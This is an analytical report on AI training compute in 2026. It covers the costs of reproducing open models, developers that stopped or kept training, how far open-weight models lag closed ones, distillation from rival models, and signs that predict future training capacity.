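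That sum includes all the time Ai2 lost to restarts, repeated post-training runs and evaluations, which lowered its overall utilization to about 23%, from 41% at full speed. The table shows how much the answer depends on the speed a team can reach. It covers a second real run, Reflection AI's Beam, and a pretraining speed record that NVIDIA set with a DeepSeek-V3 model on the same type of chip that Beam used.

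| Speed taken from | Chip | Chip-hours for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Chips for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, whole 56 days | H100 | 620 million | 290,000 |
| OLMo 3, full speed | H100 | 340 million | 160,000 |
| Beam, whole pretraining run | GB300 | 490 million | 230,000 |
| Nvidia's record | GB300 | 84 million | 39,000 |

A GB300 has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100. Nvidia's engineers got nearly six times as much computation out of each GB300 as Reflection got out of each of its chips, though a record attempt presumably leaves out the failures and restarts of a real run, and the two may count operations differently. Skill could still easily change the hardware cost by a factor of two or three, but it could not make up the difference between 1,024 chips and tens of thousands.

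The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* puts Ai2's joint project with Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation at $152 million. If Ai2 spent all of it on rented H100s and used them as it did for OLMo 3, it could do one training run of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an eighth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

Hardware for the final run is also only part of the cost. If final runs took 10–23% of research compute, as they did at OpenAI and MiniMax, a $1.2 billion run would imply a research compute budget of $5 billion to $12 billion, spread over several models. A team with a perfect record of a rival's experiments could skip most of them and save a good part of the difference.

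### Would money be enough?

Arcee is the best example for people who think published recipes are enough for a well-funded newcomer. It trained Trinity Large on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 33 days and spent about $20 million, half of all the venture capital it had raised. That comes to $12 per chip-hour, several times any plausible rent, so the total must cover much more than the final run. The model scored 91.9 on a test of agent tasks where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.3. Developers also seem to work out the missing pieces fairly fast. ByteDance and Tsinghua recovered R1's reinforcement learning gains within two months, and Marin can forecast its own runs. Luo and colleagues even say that affordable, open pretraining is practical today.

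The opposing view is that published work is only enough to match older models. Arcee's model nearly tied Opus 4.6 on agent tasks but trailed it on general reasoning, scoring 76.3% on GPQA against 89.2%. Puro-2B matched a model from 2024, and OLMo 3 partly matched one that was seven months old. Meta had chips, money and its own records, yet its Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly beat its rivals, which would be surprising if unpublished experience mattered little.

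Both sides can accept most of this evidence, but they disagree about how long rediscovery takes compared with how fast the frontier moves. For small and mid-sized models, rediscovery is now fast enough that a competent group with a few million dollars can use published material to get within about a year of the best open-weight models of the same size. At the frontier, the unpublished parts still seem to matter a great deal, because finding each missing answer takes an expensive large-scale experiment, and because some questions only come up on clusters that no open project has had.

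A rich newcomer can get around this by hiring the people who know. In March 2026 Microsoft recruited Hanna Hajishirzi, who led OLMo, and Ali Farhadi, Ai2's former chief executive, for its new superintelligence team. At the same time, Ai2's main funder was turning away from costly model research. Anyone can still download everything needed for OLMo 3, but Ai2 has to build the next model without Hajishirzi. It has since recruited at least one experienced replacement. In Ai2's *omai compute now live*, a member of the original OLMo team writes about returning to the institute as its new government-backed cluster came into use.

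## Who has kept training new models, and can this be forecast?

Ai2 is still preparing a new generation of OLMo despite losing senior people to Microsoft. In 2024 three American start-ups lost founders or staff to larger companies, and at least two of them stopped training frontier models. Several Chinese developers kept training new models over the same period with modest compute budgets.

### Seven developers

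| Developer | What happened | Explanation given | Money or compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft paid it and hired from it in 2024 | Microsoft explained only the payment | — |
| Adept | Amazon hired its founders and most of its staff in 2024 | Raising money for large models would distract it from its product | $415 million raised by March 2023 |
| Character.AI | Google licensed its technology and hired its founders in 2024 | Training had become too expensive, and many other pretrained models were available | Enough cash for 18 months after the deal |
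| Meta | Kept training after Llama 4 but stopped opening its best models | Open versions to follow "eventually" | About 1.0 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Kept releasing open-weight models | Chips, not money, are the limit | About 10,000 A100s from 2021, later H800s |
| Moonshot | Released a major model every six months | Gains came from better model design | Rents chips, mostly abroad; no published count |
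| Z.ai | Kept releasing models, but its next flagship is late | Better design lets a smaller model match larger ones | $216 million on outside research compute in a year |

The evidence on Inflection is thin and doesn't show whether the company could have paid for another model. A Microsoft spokesperson said the payment was needed to make Inflection's investors whole and to prevent lawsuits over trade secrets, according to Fortune (2024). Microsoft denied that it chose this structure to avoid antitrust regulators, and the US Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation.

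Adept was building AI agents to operate office software. According to GeekWire, it wrote that continuing with its original plan would have meant "spending significant attention on fundraising" for its own large models. The DeepLearning.AI article *Amazon Onboards Adept* reports that Adept had also explored selling itself to several companies, including Meta.

Character.AI, a chatbot company, gave two explanations for moving away from training its own models. In an August 2024 statement quoted by Willison (2024), it wrote that many more pretrained models had become available, so it would rely more on other companies' models and put its effort into post-training. Its interim chief executive, who took over that month, later told the Financial Times that training frontier models "got insanely expensive", as Capital Brief reported. Free models made it less worthwhile for the company to train its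 own just as the cost of doing so rose, even with 20 million monthly users.

Money alone does not explain why some start-ups stopped training new models while other developers continued. Adept's $415 million would have covered Z.ai's disclosed bill for outside research compute for nearly two years. The Chinese developers probably had more patient backers. DeepSeek began inside a hedge fund that managed $8 billion, according to Mint's *Don’t look now, but China’s AI is catching up fast*, and Z.ai could sell shares to the public. Rich companies also offered to hire the American start-ups' staff, which made stopping attractive.

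Meta is the clearest case of a developer with plenty of chips and a disappointing model. After Llama 4, staff reportedly discussed replacing the open-weight Behemoth with a closed model, and Epoch AI wrote in April that the next generation would apparently be closed too, with open versions promised for later. Meta has since kept Muse Spark 1.1 proprietary, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. By November 2026 Meta's models were again ahead of the Chinese ones on a widely used index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. With about a million H100-equivalents, Meta could train another generation after one failed, which a start-up that spends half its capital on a single model usually can't do.

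### How far behind are the open-weight models?

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all let people download their models' parameters. The lag between open-weight and closed models is therefore a rough measure of how well these developers have kept up.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a public closed model first scored at least as high as an open-weight model on the same index to when the open-weight model's parameters became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. At their launches, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95, so the lag has stayed between about two and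 six months without a clear trend. Developers may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

Other researchers have found longer lags with other tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for general ability and hacking skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also measures hacking skill. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with secret questions.

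| Who measured | What they tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 6 months (Ergo) |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skill | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skill | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in most of 2025 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
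| *How far behind are open models?* | Secret benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, for questions they have seen, so the secret benchmarks are probably the better guide to its usefulness. Two judgements of individual models are consistent with this. US government evaluators put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, according to FutureSearch. Raschka measured Kimi K3's lag at about three months, but Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six because he expected the model to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

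It is harder to tell whether the gap is widening. In April, the best open-weight models scored 54 and GPT-5.5 scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 on the same company's index, a gap three times as large. But Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, partly by adding ones on which Chinese models do worse. Raschka's figures, from another Artificial Analysis index that keeps a common scale over time, don't show a comparable jump.

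### Does compute decide who keeps up?

In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI doubted that efficiency could close a tenfold compute gap. It considered three ways to try: inventing better methods, copying other people's, and training on the outputs of stronger models. These narrow the gap only if they help the developer with less compute more than the one with more compute, because if both become twice as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

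Poorer developers can more easily risk new ideas, because a failure costs less in a smaller training run. But richer developers can pay researchers more. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI also pointed out that Transformer-based language models, the rules for predicting gains from scale, and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. It judged that richer companies probably innovate faster.

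Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Yet a developer that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai use more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying has not replaced much of their experimental work.

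Epoch AI expected only the third route, distillation, to save the poorer developer several times its compute. The measured lags allow a rough check on that conclusion. If compute alone determined ability, and training compute at the frontier grew fivefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would trail by

log 10 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.4 years, or about 17 months.

A lag of four months corresponds to a factor of 1.7 in compute (5 to the power of 4/12), so a developer that close behind has made up about sixfold of the tenfold gap. At eight months the factor is 2.9, and the developer has made up about 3.4-fold. Both results fit Epoch AI's "several times". They probably overstate what the poorer developers achieved themselves, because better methods also move the frontier forward. A developer that adopted those methods as they spread would trail by less than 17 months, even without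 innovations of its own.

Companies with a lot of compute have sometimes done no better than companies with less, which is the best evidence against a simple link between compute and success. In July 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was better at tasks such as creating software than anything Google then sold, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. Google DeepMind was using about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A year earlier, Z.ai's disclosed spending would have rented about 12,000 H100s, and even if its compute had since grown tenfold, Google DeepMind would have had more than ten times as much. Amazon owns one of the world's largest chip fleets, yet its Ergo trailed the closed frontier by twice as long as Moonshot's model did. Tencent said its November 2024 model performed about as well as a Llama 3.1 model, and researchers cited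 by Mint thought it had probably used about a tenth as much compute.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called it "surprising" that closed models had not pulled further ahead given their compute (quoted by 4o4 AI). He added that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, which would mean that their lead is larger than benchmarks show. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), he suggested that closed developers could now dominate in one technical area, perhaps by training directly on feedback from their users, which developers with few users can't easily copy.

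A large compute budget doesn't guarantee a good model, and developers with small budgets can keep training new ones. But none of the five open-weight models for which Raschka gives a launch lag matched the best closed model available at the time. The Chinese developers have stayed a few months behind the overall leader for about two years, which is remarkable given their budgets.

### What distillation contributes

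Distillation gives the clearest advantage to developers that are behind, and it needs little text. Epoch AI estimated that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Even 100 billion tokens is only about a third of one per cent of the text on which Z.ai pretrained GLM-5.

Distillation gives small models only some of the teacher's ability. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA's science questions, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. The smaller one did far better on a set of maths problems, scoring 83.9% against R1's 97.3%, so a developer's distilled model can look much closer to its teacher on some tests than on others. Epoch AI doubted that distillation could replace large-scale reinforcement learning. Lambert wrote in Interconnects in April that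 leading American developers pay enormous sums for new practice environments, and that developers a little way behind, often Chinese, buy the same environments later at a steep discount.

A US official familiar with the July US-China talks said the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports both views, along with a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The review shows that distillation is common, but not how much it helped the leading models. In one project, Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned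 them into 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. They warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation would depend on other people's breakthroughs.

Both sides have a stake in the argument, since the official was defending a policy and the other two were defending an industry's reputation. Zvi took a position between them on Kimi K3. He thought distillation from Claude was clearly part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story", and that K3's size, 2.8 trillion parameters, explained many of its gains. Moonshot has credited changes to the model's design.

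More direct evidence has come from American companies' efforts to stop distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected campaigns by Chinese developers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but did not, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to one person familiar with the matter. Another person said that Moonshot's work slowed too, and that the company began to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead. The delay to Z.ai's flagship model suggests that distillation is more than a convenience. However, these accounts are anonymous, and the model also faces the new limits on rented chips, so nobody can yet separate the two causes.

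The chip rule may do more damage. If Moonshot loses all its overseas compute, it expects to go 12 months or longer between major releases, up from its usual six, and Kimi K4 could slip to around mid-2027. It has also scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. If no better open-weight model appeared before July 2027, Raschka's 93-day lag would grow by 210 days, to about ten months. Another developer, or a smaller Moonshot update, would probably narrow the lag before then. Tom's Hardware reported a similar estimate of up to nine months for the gap between Chinese and Western models.

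### A forecast from June 2025

In June 2025, a forecaster posted an analysis online that named five companies as the only ones with frontier-scale training compute that were also trying to build human-level AI: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The forecaster expected that Google and OpenAI would clearly still have such compute in 2026, that the other three plausibly would, and that nobody else was in contention. The forecaster reasoned that a frontier training system in 2026 would need about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and a gigawatt of power, would cost $35 billion to $45 billion, and would have to be started almost immediately.

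At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that system is roughly a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has since estimated what each company was using, which allows a score:

| Forecast for 2026 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google and OpenAI clearly have enough | 1.6 million and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Right |
| Anthropic plausibly does | 1.2 million at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million by mid-2026 | Right, but too cautious |
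| Meta plausibly does | 1.0 million at the end of 2025 | Right, narrowly |
| xAI plausibly does | 0.6 million at the end of 2025, about 1.1 million by mid-2026 | Right by mid-2026 |
| No other company does | No sixth company known at that scale | Probably right |

The score makes the forecast look better than it was, for two reasons. First, the figures cover each company's whole fleet, including chips used to serve customers and run experiments, whereas the forecast was about a single training system. Second, the five companies had already pulled ahead by June 2025, so a forecast of no change would have scored just as well. To be ready in 2026, a sixth company would have had to order its chips and start building by then, and no such project was visible. The forecast was in effect based on construction already under way, and such forecasts tend to be reliable for about a year.

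The forecast was much less useful for predicting whose models would be best. The forecaster thought that reinforcement learning on large models would require very large groups of tightly linked chips, and that only Google and OpenAI clearly had them. Anthropic, whose main campus used Amazon chips in smaller groups, led the public rankings in December 2026. The forecaster also did not foresee that SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, would rent part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Companies far below the million-chip threshold kept releasing models a few months behind the leaders. The forecaster had not ruled this out, but had not suggested it either.

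### Newer laboratories

FutureSearch has forecast how much compute several newer laboratories will have in 2028. Its median is 0.21 gigawatts for Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean and other former Google researchers launched in August 2026, and 0.12 gigawatts for Reflection AI, the developer of Beam. The range for Reflection is very wide. Its low end is almost zero because FutureSearch sees about a 25% chance that a larger company will hire away Reflection's team, as happened to Adept. A large hardware deal would put Reflection's compute far above the median.

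At 1.4 kilowatts each, about 150,000 H100s could run on 0.21 gigawatts. Using them all for 90 days at 30% utilization, Discovery Loop could do a training run of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. With GB200s it could do about 6 × 10²⁶, and with the chips it is likely to have by 2028, more. In 2028, that would match the largest runs of 2025. Anthropic expects to have more than 16 times as much power by the end of 2026.

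Other newcomers have announced larger compute plans or none. Thinking Machines Lab has an agreement with Nvidia for at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin chips, starting in early 2027, though FutureSearch lowered its forecast slightly because of the cost. Safe Superintelligence agreed to a partnership with Nvidia in July 2026. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March but by mid-October had not disclosed a dedicated compute contract with a stated size.

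Prices and contract terms make these plans hard to carry out. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that cloud companies used to rent clusters without long commitments but now want multi-year contracts, often with up to 30% paid upfront, and sometimes a guarantor. At the price Anthropic agreed with Nscale, 0.12 gigawatts would cost about $2 billion a year. A five-year contract would cost $9.8 billion, and a 30% deposit would be $2.9 billion. AMI's funding round would cover about a third of that deposit.

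Even signed agreements can fall through. Arcee, the developer of Trinity Large, had secured money and computing capacity from an infrastructure partner, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data centre ran late. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that "lots of things have been announced and then canceled", and that builders often deliver less than they promised. The shortage also affects much smaller projects. In 2025, one start-up needed 120 GPUs for two months and could not find a suitable contract.

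### Will growth in compute slow down?

In 2025, Epoch AI forecast that OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute in about 2035, or somewhat earlier if lead times grow more slowly than it assumed. This forecast is about developers' whole fleets of chips. Epoch AI still expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, because developers could give them a larger share of their chips.

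Epoch AI also argues that because nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, investors are likely to fund one step at a time and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next. Larger steps take longer to build, so investors wait longer for each result, and each wait gives them another chance to stop.

The forecast slowdown has not yet appeared in OpenAI's spending. In mid-2025, Epoch AI put the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at about 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Some of that increase pays for higher prices rather than more chips. The price of a one-year H100 rental rose 60% in a year, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Hindustan Times. The forecast mainly concerns the end of the decade, so one year of fast growth is weak evidence against it.

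### Signs to watch

Several public indicators help to predict whether a particular developer will be able to train its next model, each over a different period:

| Indicator | How far ahead it helps | Example in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction progress | 6 months to 2 years | TeraWulf's Kentucky site for Anthropic, due across 2027 and 2028 |
| Contracted capacity | 12–18 months, longer for sites not yet begun | Thinking Machines' gigawatt, from early 2027 |
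| Delivery dates | Until the date, but delays often emerge late | Lambda's missed lease, which lets either side cancel $34.9 billion |
| Cash against payments due | About a year | Anthropic's $131.9 billion in September, against $70.7 billion due within 12 months |
| Exit dates | Notice period, often about 3 months | SpaceXAI's contracts with Anthropic, which could end in late April 2027 |
| Licence deadlines | Until the date | 17 February 2027 for Chinese companies renting chips abroad |

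A building with power and chips is the strongest of these signs, and an announced contract without a site is the weakest. Contracts can also overstate how much capacity a company needs. Hindustan Times reports that some companies sign for extra capacity as a hedge, and that some start-ups have had to resell capacity after customers failed to appear. Late releases are useful too, but they only confirm a problem that started months earlier. Z.ai's missed date became public in the same month that the new chip rule took effect.

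Outsiders know least about private Chinese companies. One of them, Moonshot, told investors in July that it planned to list in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report that Zvi relays. A prospectus might give the first reliable figure for Moonshot's spending on compute, as MiniMax's and Z.ai's listings did for theirs.

These signs make it very likely that the five companies in the 2025 forecast will have enough chips for another generation within the next year, barring a war or a collapse in funding. Moonshot and Z.ai will probably release further models, but later than they planned. The indicators are of little use beyond about two years, because most of the capacity that will matter then is still only planned, and nobody knows what investors will think of the models released in between.

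### Stopping by choice or by law

A developer can also stop training frontier models while it still has money. Character.AI had enough for another 18 months when it stopped. In a large company, managers may end one line of research to give another more resources. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, Character.AI's co-founder, according to Hindustan Times. Less than two years later it cut his team's compute in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI. Google's total capacity was growing the whole time, so a forecast based on its chip count would have missed this.

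People who build on open-weight models can stop getting new open releases in a series even when its developer keeps training. Alibaba's larger Qwen 4 is available only through the company's own service, and Google had not released a successor to its open Gemma 4 models between April and late November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Baidu moved in the opposite direction, releasing ERNIE 4.5 openly after DeepSeek-R1's success despite its earlier commitment to closed models.

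Governments can end a series of models more abruptly. The November rule on rented chips may halve the pace of Moonshot's releases within a year. In July some people in the Trump administration were pushing to put Chinese model makers on trade blacklists, which could cut them off from American suppliers and customers. A law that banned or paused training above a certain size would stop even a developer with chips, cash, staff and complete records, and it could take effect in less time than it takes to build a data centre.
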